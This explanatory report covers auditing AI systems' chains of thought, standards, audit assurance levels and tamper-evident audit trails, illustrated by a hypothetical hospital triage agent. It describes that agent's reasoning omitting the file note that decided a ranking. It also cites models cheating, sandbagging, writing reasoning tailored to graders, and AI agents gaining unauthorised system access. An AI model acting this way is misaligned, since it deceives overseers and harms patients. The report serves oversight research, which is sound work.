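# Auditing the Reasoning of AI Systems: Standards, Human Oversight and Legal Liability

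## What the reasoning of an AI system is and why anyone audits it

Many AI systems now write out their reasoning before they answer a question or take an action. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It is usually in ordinary language, so a person can read it, and auditors, regulators and courts would like to use it as evidence of why a system acted as it did. An audit is an examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria by someone independent of those who built it. Auditing an AI system's reasoning means including the chain of thought in that examination and deciding how far to trust it. That decision is the hard part, because a model can write a sensible explanation for an answer that in fact came from something else.

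### A hospital case

Suppose a hospital emergency department sees 20,000 patients a year, about 55 a day, and uses an AI agent to rank them by urgency. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or changing records, with little human direction at each step. This one opens each patient's file, reads the complaint and vital signs, and enters the patient's place in the queue. A nurse confirms each ranking before it takes effect.

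Some files contain a note from earlier staff that the patient "attends often". The note can lower a patient's ranking without appearing in the chain of thought, which covers pulse, temperature and pain and concludes "non-urgent". If the note wrongly determines 200 rankings a year, one in a hundred, that is about four a week among some 380 others, and the nurse who reads the stated reasons finds nothing odd in them. The agent ranks one patient with such a note as non-urgent, and the patient gets worse in the waiting room and suffers an injury. Nobody yet knows whether the note caused that ranking.

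Several parties will have to answer questions about it. A model developer trained the underlying language model. A second company built the triage product on that model, wrote the agent's instructions, connected it to the hospital's records and sold the result. Both are developers in the broad sense of organisations that build a model or system, which the European Union's AI Act calls "providers". The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The nurse is the overseer, whose job is to check the system and overrule it if necessary. The patient had no say in these arrangements and has probably never seen the agent's reasoning.

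### How a model comes to write its reasoning

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model runs a fixed sequence of calculations over the text so far to produce each new token, adds it to the end, and repeats the process. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought before it answers or acts.

Users could get something similar from older chat models by asking them to "think step by step". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains how a reasoning model's chain of thought differs. A chat model's steps are part of its reply, so they have to be as helpful and polite as the rest of it. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and reward, and base the reward on the final answer. They leave the chain of thought largely ungraded, so the training in effect selects whatever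 intermediate text best leads to a rewarded answer. At least where the developer has used this method, the chain of thought is working material that nobody has polished for an audience.

Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model first works out that 1071 is twice 462 with 147 left over, then that 462 is three times 147 with 21 left over, and finally that 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21. Each step produces a number that the next one needs. The reasoning can be much longer on harder problems. OpenAI's documentation page *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens.

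An agent adds a loop of tool requests and results. In another of Anthropic's examples, the user asks about the weather in Paris. The model reasons, writes a request to a weather tool and pauses. Ordinary software outside the model runs the request and sends back "20°C, sunny". The model then makes another request or replies. In the hospital, the tools would be the patient file, the vital-signs readings and the queue. A trace is the full record of one run: the input, the chain of thought, the actions, their results and the final output.

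An auditor can rely on some parts of a trace more than others. The surrounding software can log actions and results regardless of what the model writes about itself. A good trace of the injured patient's ranking would show that the agent had opened the page containing the note, even if the chain of thought didn't mention it, but would not show that the note affected the ranking.

### Three things that go by the name of reasoning

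"Reasoning" can mean the computation inside the network, the raw chain of thought, or the summary that users often see. The computation consists of very large arrays of numbers, which researchers need special tools to interpret. The raw chain of thought is the text exactly as the model produced it. The summary is written afterwards from that text.

The difference matters in commercial practice. Anthropic's documentation states that customers never receive the raw chain of thought. A different model summarizes it, and the newer Claude models return no reasoning text by default. Anthropic sends customers the full reasoning only in encrypted form, so that they can return it to Anthropic's servers in the next step of a conversation. OpenAI also withholds the raw text of its hosted models' reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. With open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone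 may download and run, whoever runs the model can access the raw text. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* gives those who host its open-weight models a convention for passing that text on.

An auditor may therefore have any one of the three without the others. With a copy of an open-weight model, an auditor can study the computation as far as the budget allows, but have no text from the night of the injury because nobody saved it. A court might obtain the stored chain of thought from a developer but be unable to run the network that produced it. If the product runs on a hosted model, the hospital's own auditor may have only summaries.

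In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) add a further layer, the explanation that a product displays to its user, such as the line or two that the nurse in the hospital reads beside the ranking. They argue that each step away from the computation can lose information or add distortion. A summary may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, and may drop the hedging, backtracking and self-corrections that help a reader judge how sure the model was. A displayed explanation may go further and favour clarity or persuasion. Their experiments covered only the computation and the raw text, so they have not measured these effects in summaries or displayed explanations. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a customer who never sees the raw text cannot check this.

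### Faithfulness and monitorability

Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought accurately describes what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) breaks it into conditions. The steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and the text must include all the relevant causes. If someone can reverse a statement in the text and still get the same answer, the answer did not depend on that statement. The paper reviews experiments in which models violated each condition, and it gives medical diagnosis as a setting where a plausible rationale could hide a recommendation's dependence on an irrelevant pattern.

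The hospital's note is incomplete. Everything the agent wrote about pulse and temperature may be true, and may have counted towards the ranking, but the note omits the decisive factor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling every such omission unfaithful. A computation spread across a whole network inevitably loses something when reduced to a few paragraphs, and in their view a text can be incomplete without misrepresenting the process. Barez and colleagues accept part of this, as they do not require a one-to-one match between text and computation. The disagreement matters a good deal for scoring models, but less to the injured patient, because the omitted factor made the ranking wrong.

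Monitorability is how well a reader of a system's trace can determine a specified fact about the system's behaviour. The reader, called a monitor, may be a person or a second AI model that reads traces and flags problems. OpenAI calls the property two-sided because it depends on both the system and the monitor, and a more capable monitor learns more from the same trace. Monitorability also depends on the fact in question. A trace might clearly show that an agent skipped the blood-pressure reading but give no sign that a note swayed it.

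A chain of thought can be partly unfaithful and still reveal the important part of how a model reached its answer. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives an invented example in which a model receives a hard mathematics problem along with the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model fails to solve the problem, then writes that it dreamed it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, wonders what 16 plus 7 is, and answers 23. The dream is fictional and the text never admits that the model was given a clue, but all of the clue's arithmetic is there, and no reader would conclude that the model had solved the original problem.

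The hospital's agent could produce something similar. Suppose it wrote that the patient "knows the department well and will be comfortable waiting". The sentence doesn't mention the file note, and the agent made up the claim about comfort, but a monitor looking for the influence of past visits would flag the sentence. In the case as described, the agent writes nothing like this, so reading its reasoning more carefully would not help.

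The reverse can happen too. A chain of thought might report every cause of a ranking but run to several thousand words, and a nurse with a full waiting room would miss the cause that mattered. Li and colleagues conclude that evidence for one property does not establish the other, and that anyone making a claim about oversight should declare which one they tested. METR regards strict faithfulness as a very high standard that most safety analyses may not need to meet. That seems right where the aim is to catch a known kind of misconduct. A court that asks why this patient received this ranking needs something closer to faithfulness, because text that only raises suspicion does not establish the actual cause.

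### The position paper of July 2025

In a joint position paper of July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, some forty researchers argued for reading AI systems' chains of thought (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They included staff of the competing laboratories OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government research body). The paper calls readable reasoning a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety. The researchers wrote as individuals, and the paper states that its views are not necessarily those of their employers.

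Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to be informative. The first is necessity. In the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, information passes through a stack of layers each time the model produces a token. It can return from a late layer to an early one only if the model writes a token, which then enters at the first layer on the next pass. A calculation with more consecutive steps than a single pass can hold must therefore run through the chain of thought. The second reason is propensity. Models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, and researchers had already found models explicitly stating an intention to cheat. Korbak and colleagues regard propensity as the weaker support, because a change in training could remove it.

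A sophisticated cyberattack takes planning, which requires working memory, so a model may have to write out its reasoning to carry one out. Letting a remark in a hospital file influence a ranking requires neither planning nor working memory, and could easily happen within one pass through the network. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that some harmful actions need little reasoning, and that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety. The case for reading chains of thought is strongest for elaborate misconduct and weakest for the small, steady biases that hospitals, banks and employers have most cause to worry about.

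The paper called the opportunity fragile because it depends on how developers currently build models. Much heavier reinforcement learning could let the text drift away from readable English. Developers might grade the chain of thought directly, for instance to make it shorter or more polite, and so teach models to write what graders like. Training aimed only at the final output can have a similar effect, since the same network writes both. New designs might also let models do long calculations internally, without writing any text. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, repeated the warning in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). By December 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible had begun to weaken.

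Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They made no recommendation on whether to show users the chain of thought. Showing it would let outsiders spot problems, but fear of embarrassment or lawsuits could also push companies to train models to write reasoning that looks safe, which might destroy its value as evidence. Auditors and courts could create the same pressure, because developers have more reason to tidy a chain of thought when its contents have greater consequences for them.

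### What an audit is, and when it happens

A capability test measures what a system can do. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's evaluations as measurements of capabilities that may pose risks. A test of the triage agent might score it on a thousand past patients whose correct ranking doctors have agreed on. An agent whose only fault was the 200 wrong rankings would score about 99 per cent, and a hospital might well be very pleased with that.

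In live monitoring, a monitor reads the trace of each ranking as real cases come in and can raise an alarm or hold the ranking back. An auditor does neither the testing nor the monitoring but may examine both, asking whether the test included patients with the note and whether the monitor would have caught the note's influence. The audit also covers the organisation, including who keeps the records, how long the nurse has for each patient, and what happens when she disagrees with the agent. It ends in a conclusion that the auditor must be able to defend.

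People examine an AI system's reasoning before deployment, during use and after a harm. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), uses "auditing" for checking models at the first stage, "monitoring" for watching them at the second and "investigating" for looking into incidents at the third. Auditors in the wider sense may do all three.

Before the hospital starts using the agent, an auditor can test it on imaginary patients without risk to anyone, and the hospital can still refuse the product. Once the agent is in use, the auditor has real rankings to examine, but there are a great many of them. An auditor who drew 100 of the year's rankings at random would have more than a one-in-three chance of drawing none of the 200 bad ones, and the chain of thought for any bad ranking drawn would contain no trace of the note.

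After the injury, the question narrows to one patient's ranking. The hospital's investigators want to know whether two words in a file made that patient wait several hours longer, and they have to work with whatever records the hospital, the product company and the model developer happened to keep. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) see a growing need for this kind of inquiry after a summer in which AI agents from several leading developers gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. In such cases, investigators want to know what the agent was trying to do.

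## Which standards an audit can be held to

An auditor needs criteria before starting work, because calling the triage agent "acceptable" means little until somebody has defined what counts as acceptable. Some standards apply to AI systems and set out what a system must do or how the organisation behind it must operate. Others apply to the audit itself, including how much access the auditor needs and who may pay for the work. An auditor could meet every audit standard and still establish nothing about a chain of thought if the criteria for the system don't cover it. By December 2026 auditors could choose from standards of both kinds, but little in them dealt with reasoning.

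### Management standards from ISO and NIST

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It applies to organisations that build or use AI, and covers how they manage it through policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal checks. The product company or the hospital could obtain a certificate against the standard, which would show that the organisation manages its AI in an orderly way, but not how good the triage agent's rankings are. The standard predates commercial reasoning models and includes no test for a chain of thought.

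ISO/IEC 42006 followed in 2025 and sets requirements for the bodies that audit organisations against 42001, such as the competence and impartiality of their staff. It covers how those audits are done and relies on 42001 for what they check. A hospital could hold a certificate from a fully qualified body while the note in the file still determined 200 rankings a year.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work of managing risk under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It comes a little closer to covering reasoning, since it lists being "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. But it sets out outcomes to aim for and provides no certificate or score. A hospital could use it to decide that hidden influences on rankings are a risk worth measuring,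 but would have to find its own way to measure them.

### The European standards

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest requirements short of a ban on systems with high-risk uses, but it states those requirements in general terms. The European Commission has asked two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that supply the technical detail. Developers don't have to follow these standards. Once the Commission has reviewed a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, however, the standard gives a "presumption of conformity". The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that authorities then presume a developer who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

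The first standard to get that far is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force, on citation, to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation that helps developers show they meet the quality management requirements in Article 17 of the Act. A 42001 certificate is no substitute. BSI (2026), the British standards body, said in a July webinar that existing standards do not map onto Article 17 as written. Like 42001, though, EN 18286 is about the organisation. An auditor can use it to check whether the product company has a procedure for testing its agent, but it does not specify what the agent's reasoning has to show.

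A series of drafts called the "AI trustworthiness framework" deals more directly with the AI system itself. The part on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026 and covers which events a system must record and how to store and protect the records. Its contents list has no heading on chains of thought. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that a companion international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June but had not been published. Another part covers transparency, and StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives its scope as terminology, requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market.

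The part on human oversight matters most to the nurse. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards institute's edition of the draft, includes testing for automation bias (people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it), help with interpreting outputs, and functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing them. It has no heading on the model's reasoning. A developer might well decide to log the chain of thought under one draft and display it to the nurse under another, but the headings in the two drafts don't establish whether either is required.

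These standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small expert group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. DIN was still taking comments on the human oversight draft a week into that quarter.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

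The missing standards helped delay the AI Act's high-risk duties, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postpones these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

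Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so the December 2027 deadline applies to the hospital's agent. If the product also counts as a medical device that needs outside certification, the rules for regulated products may apply as well, which could change both the deadline and who checks compliance. The developer of a stand-alone triage system assesses its own compliance, but a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for the work, often examines regulated products. The amended Act makes the AI requirements part of that examination.

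A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private hospital that bought the triage agent in 2026 could therefore use it for years outside the high-risk rules, as long as the agent's design did not change significantly.

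The rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model underneath the agent, already apply. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2025 as the date they took effect and 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission starts enforcing them. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must evaluate the models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

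The July amendments also allow the Commission's AI Office to appoint independent auditors to help it supervise certain AI systems. According to Orrick, the Office has exclusive powers over systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and over systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The triage product and its model come from different companies, so a national authority would ordinarily supervise the product.

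### The code of practice and its model report

The European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in July 2025 to help developers of these models comply. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It would cover the developer of the hospital's underlying model if that model were advanced enough, but not the triage product.

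A developer that signs up to this chapter must send the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market, though the Office may allow a short delay. The report describes the model, justifies the claim that its risks are acceptable and gives the results of the relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each. It also includes any available reports from outside evaluators or explains why there were none. The developer generally has to update the report every six months for its most capable models.

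The code mentions reasoning only in examples. Developers might filter out training data that encourages unfaithful chains of thought, or adopt new techniques for making reasoning transparent. They might support the accuracy of an evaluation with reasoning traces that evaluators can read and that represent the model's "inner workings". They might also report to the AI Office that a model's chain of thought has become "less legible by humans". The code sets no scale for legibility and no threshold for unacceptable loss, so a developer could report a decline and release the model anyway.

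The code gives auditors more help with access. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of its appendix on outside evaluators, these evaluators must receive adequate access, for example to chains of thought. Developers may go without them if the model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one, or if the developers can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts.

### Four levels of assurance

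*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for how to audit AI developers. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous work by third parties, who verify developers' claims about safety and security and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. "Frontier" systems are general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available, and the proposal concentrates on those whose trained parameters are not public.

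The audit covers the company as a whole, because an auditor who examined only a flagship product might correctly report that it is safe and miss a riskier internal system. Results also go out of date when a company changes the software around a model. If the triage company rewrote its agent's instructions a week after an audit, the auditor's findings might no longer hold, even though the underlying model would be the same.

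An assurance level grades how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, given the access and time the auditors had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They describe their cost figures as very uncertain, and their dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment soon.

| Level | Time | Main access | Resistance to deception | Cost and readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
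|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, including its chains of thought; some internal documents | Takes the company's statements largely at face value | $300,000 to $600,000; feasible now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; samples of training and testing logs; safety documents; interviews across departments | Relies mainly on direct evidence, but assumes no active deception | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
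| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and safety-related internal communications | Detects most concealment, but not the most sophisticated | Possibly several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Designed to catch deliberate cheating by a company with ample resources | Possibly several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

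The auditor receives chains of thought even at AAL-1, and the higher levels mostly add ways to check them. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, looks for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming, and confirms that the model under examination is the one customers use. At AAL-3 the auditor may investigate any system or decision and watches for changes over several years. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and the paper suggests it for tasks such as verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

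Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that this group could, for example, consist of companies that produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

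The paper makes no recommendation for organisations that only use AI systems, such as the hospital. The triage company might count as a developer, since the definition includes firms that significantly extend a model's abilities, for instance by giving it tools. For particular high-risk settings, the paper calls for audits in addition to those at the frontier developers.

The levels would help the hospital less than one might expect from their names. Nobody is hiding the effect of the "attends often" note, so an AAL-1 auditor who thought to test for it could find it, while a far more expensive audit might miss it. A higher level makes the auditor's conclusion more reliable, but somebody still has to decide what the auditor should investigate. Resistance to deception would matter more after the injury, when the companies might lose something by answering honestly.

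### Licensed auditors and compulsory audits

Anyone can currently offer to audit an AI system. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public supervision, as in the auditing of company accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal, sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. An equivalent for AI would seek government approval for its standards, check the quality of audits and withdraw accreditation from auditors who fell short, which would bar them from any work that the law reserved for accredited firms.

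The paper argues for involving both government and the private sector, because governments have trouble hiring enough specialists and keeping up with the technology, while a purely private system could decline into paperwork that protects nobody. It recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI systems, with particularly strong requirements in areas such as health and defence, but it doesn't propose a general legal duty to be audited. A public hospital would then have to ask for an audit before buying the triage agent. The EU already does something similar for regulated products, some of which can't go on sale until an officially approved organisation, called a notified body, has examined them.

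Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. AEF-1, which Brundage and colleagues call the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation, covers evaluators' independence and the terms on which they work. For example, it requires them to disclose financial dependence on the company they are evaluating.

Licensing would make it easier to hold auditors accountable, but it could not by itself make their verdicts on reasoning comparable. Licensed accountants can agree on a company's profits because they apply the same accounting rules. AI auditors have no such rule for deciding whether chains of thought are faithful enough, so two of them could read the same thousand and disagree, even if both were licensed.

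### Cost, immature methods and who pays

If the hospital paid for an AAL-1 audit alone, it would cost an estimated $15 to $30 for each patient the hospital sees in a year. Brundage and colleagues reply that an audit of the underlying model serves every business that builds on it, and that automation could lower the price. That argument holds for faults that appear wherever the model is used, but the "attends often" note is in one hospital's files. An auditor at the model developer would have no reason to test for it, so the hospital or the triage company would still have to pay for a local examination. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge that voluntary audits put careful companies at a disadvantage, because less careful competitors avoid the expense. This is probably the best argument for making audits compulsory.

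Critics can also object that the methods are too immature to support a certificate, and the proposal concedes much of this. It finds no universally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing frontier systems. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary customer, and many tests had doubtful validity. The proposal recommends that auditors begin with modest conclusions, state the assumptions behind each one, and withdraw it if those assumptions no longer hold. For example, an auditor can honestly report finding no hidden influence of a particular kind in three weeks of testing, but cannot yet justify certifying that the agent's reasoning is trustworthy.

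The objection about money is harder to answer. An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to go easy on it. The paper cites Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as failures of auditors who drew most of their revenue from a few large clients. It proposes that fees never depend on the findings, that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company, that people wait before moving between auditors and developers, and that audit firms avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other fields often limit each client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees, but this may be difficult to apply to AI because there are so few developers to audit.

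None of this stops the audited company from choosing and paying its auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. The proposal rules out payment by the company only at AAL-3 and above, and asks for progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. The conflict remains at the two lower levels, which are the only ones the paper expected to be workable in 2026.

### The missing pass mark

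The Frontier Model Forum came closest to a standard for reasoning itself in its January 2026 brief. It recommends that the industry develop standard monitorability evaluations, which would score the clarity, coherence and faithfulness of a model's chain of thought. The Forum says developers should then run these evaluations and report the results, as appropriate, in the model cards they publish with new models. They should also use the scores when choosing how to build a model. For example, they might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read.

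The brief leaves developers considerable discretion, because it says other considerations may override its recommendations. It also does not recommend publishing the chains of thought themselves, because that would create pressure to tidy them. An outsider would therefore see the score but not the text behind it. A single score would also combine properties for which Li and colleagues want separate evidence. The triage agent might score very well on clarity and coherence because its account of pulse and temperature reads sensibly, and this could hide its failure to mention the note.

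As of December 2026, no standard appears to set a minimum score for faithfulness or monitorability. The brief, the code of practice, and the ISO and NIST documents set none, and nothing in the outlines of the European drafts suggests one.

A single pass mark for all systems would be hard to choose sensibly. Suppose a standard required that 99 per cent of an agent's chains of thought disclose whatever decided the outcome. The hospital's agent, with its one bad ranking in a hundred, would pass. That might be good enough for a system that recommends films, but for triage the auditor needs criteria aimed at the particular ways patients could be harmed.

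### Three criteria for the hospital

Without a standard to cite, the hospital and its auditor could write their own criteria. The three below are examples, and the hospital would have to defend its choice of figures.

1. **Hidden influence.** The auditor takes 600 past files that contain the note "attends often" and has the agent rank each patient with the note and without it. The agent fails if removing the note makes even one patient more urgent when the chain of thought had not mentioned the note.
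2. **Detection.** The auditor gives the hospital's monitor 200 traces, in 40 of which the agent has ignored an abnormal blood-pressure reading. The monitor must flag at least 36 of the 40, and no more than 8 of the 160 sound traces.
3. **Records.** The auditor picks 100 of the past year's rankings at random. Within ten working days, the hospital or its suppliers must produce the full trace of each, with the raw chain of thought and the nurse's decision. One missing record is a fail.

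The criterion on hidden influence is strict because the fault is rare. If all of the year's 20,000 files contained the note, 200 wrong rankings would be a failure rate of one per cent, and the auditor could expect about six failures among 600 files. If fewer files contained it, the failure rate would be higher, and the auditor could expect more failures. An agent with no failures in 600 files probably has a true failure rate below one in 200 for files with the note. The agent may also rank the same file differently by chance, so the auditor should run each version several times and compare the most common results. A pass would apply only to this note, and the auditor would need further tests for remarks such as "anxious" or "no fixed address".

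The detection criterion limits false alarms as well as misses. Eight false alarms in 160 is five per cent, or about three unnecessary checks a day at 55 patients a day. A nurse can manage three, but nurses would soon ignore a monitor that flagged every second patient, however many real faults it caught.

The hospital should choose its figures before the auditor begins. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering the questions, measures and conditions for success in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The hospital could already do this for hidden influence and detection, but it may be unable to meet the criterion on records if the model developer withholds the raw chain of thought.

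## What access and records an auditor needs

To check one of the triage agent's rankings, an auditor has to establish what the agent received, what it wrote and did, and which version of the product was running. The model developer, the product company and the hospital each hold some of this information. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how organisations leave such information scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and email threads, so nobody can piece together a reliable timeline when something goes wrong. The hospital's auditor would need six things.

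| What the auditor needs | Who probably has it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | Model developer | It is what the model wrote before anyone shortened or tidied it |
| Exact model version and settings | Model developer, product company | Another version may rank the same patient differently, and some settings control how much the output varies |
| Instructions to the agent | Product company | They may have told the agent to give weight to past visits |
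| Tool calls and their results | Product company, hospital | They show which pages the agent opened and what was on them at the time |
| Human approvals | Hospital, product company | They show who put the agent into use and who confirmed each ranking |
| Ability to rerun cases | Anyone who can still run the same version | The auditor can remove the note and see whether the ranking changes |

An auditor can easily overlook the agent's instructions. If the product company had told the agent to "consider previous attendance", the note's effect would be a design decision that could be reversed. The auditor would then have much less reason to examine the model's internals.

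The hospital has to save the tool results exactly as the agent received them so that an auditor can rerun the case. By the next morning, the injured patient's live file includes the injury, so running the agent on it would test a different case. The auditor also needs the model version the agent used at the time. Developers of hosted models sometimes retire old versions, but with an open-weight model, the product company can keep a copy.

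Hospitals may lack adequate evidence of human approval without realising it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of human oversight. It looks for a named reviewer with authority to decide, a trigger for intervening, an escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. In triage, the auditor would also want to know how quickly the nurse confirmed each ranking and how often she changed one.

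### Why developers withhold the raw text

One reason is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) warns that publishing complete reasoning would make distillation easier and give attackers more material for extracting private training data. Another is Korbak and colleagues' concern that developers who expect the public to read chains of thought will train models to write presentable ones.

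These reasons against publishing the text are much weaker as reasons against showing it to an auditor in confidence. Even the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels includes access to chains of thought, and developers have granted it. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, including its reasoning, for ten business days before the model's release. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test internal models with access to their chains of thought for its Frontier Risk Report. A single hospital has far less bargaining power than METR and would probably have to rely on the product company to negotiate access on its behalf.

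METR's work on OpenAI's GPT-5 illustrates how useful a model's raw reasoning can be to an auditor. METR used AI to review the reasoning, and its *Progress Report* (2025) says that this caught many cases of cheating and helped establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The public saw less of the reasoning than METR did. Lucas Sato of METR said that the redactions included some longer extracts from it, but that none of the redactions affected the conclusions.

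An auditor who sees only a summary cannot tell why something was left out. If a summary of the triage agent's reasoning omits past visits, either the agent never wrote about them, which makes its chain of thought incomplete, or the summarizing model cut them, which is a fault in the summary that the product company could fix fairly cheaply. The hospital's criterion on hidden influence depends on what the chain of thought mentions, so nobody could score it properly from summaries alone.

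As a technical compromise, Huang and colleagues propose a system that splits a chain of thought into segments and gives each auditor only some of them, so that no auditor can reconstruct the whole. Software checks simple steps such as arithmetic, while language models and people judge the rest. The auditors vote independently, and a public ledger records the votes but not the text. The design is meant to give correct results even if up to 30 per cent of the participants are malicious.

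This might work well for errors within a step, such as a wrong sum or a misread temperature, but it would not reveal that every segment leaves out the hospital's note. Each segment about pulse or pain is true and would pass. Only someone with both the full chain of thought and the patient's file could notice the omission.

### How an audit trail works

An audit trail is a dated, tamper-evident record of what a system did and who approved what. In Ojewale and colleagues' design, small pieces of software attached to existing tools report technical events as they happen, including training runs, test results, new deployments, changes to instructions or settings, and basic data about each request and response. People enter their own decisions in the same trail, whether approvals, waivers of normal safeguards, or attestations that something is true. Each of these entries includes the name of the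 person responsible, the reasons, any conditions and the supporting documents.

Every entry includes identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment it concerns, which link technical events to human decisions. Suppose the product company changed the agent's instructions on 3 March. The auditor filters the trail by the hospital's deployment identifier and finds the change, followed by an approval from the hospital's head of patient safety on 5 March. For two days, the agent ranked patients under instructions that nobody at the hospital had approved. The hospital could prevent this by requiring approval before any new deployment, a rule Ojewale and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses.

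The entries are linked by hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from a piece of data, and even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different one. The design computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it, using a standard formula called SHA-256:

- hash 1 = SHA-256(entry 1 + "GENESIS")
- hash 2 = SHA-256(entry 2 + hash 1)
- hash 3 = SHA-256(entry 3 + hash 2)

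Suppose entry 2 records the agent's ranking and entry 3 records the nurse's confirmation. If someone later changes "non-urgent" to "urgent" in entry 2, the entry no longer matches hash 2. If they also replace hash 2, it no longer matches hash 3, and so on to the end of the trail. An auditor can recompute the whole chain and find the first mismatch.

A person who controls the entire file could still change an entry, recompute every later hash and leave a chain that looks intact. Ojewale and colleagues therefore suggest adding digital signatures from each organisation or registering hashes with an outside timestamping service. They also say that recomputing the chain would reveal a shortened trail, but this is true only if a copy of the latest hash is stored elsewhere, because a chain missing its last ten entries is still internally consistent.

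The design allows for companies that won't share their records. The product company could give the hospital a signed pointer containing the location and hash of an entry in the company's own trail, plus a few harmless details such as the model version. The hospital's auditor could then confirm that the entry exists without reading it.

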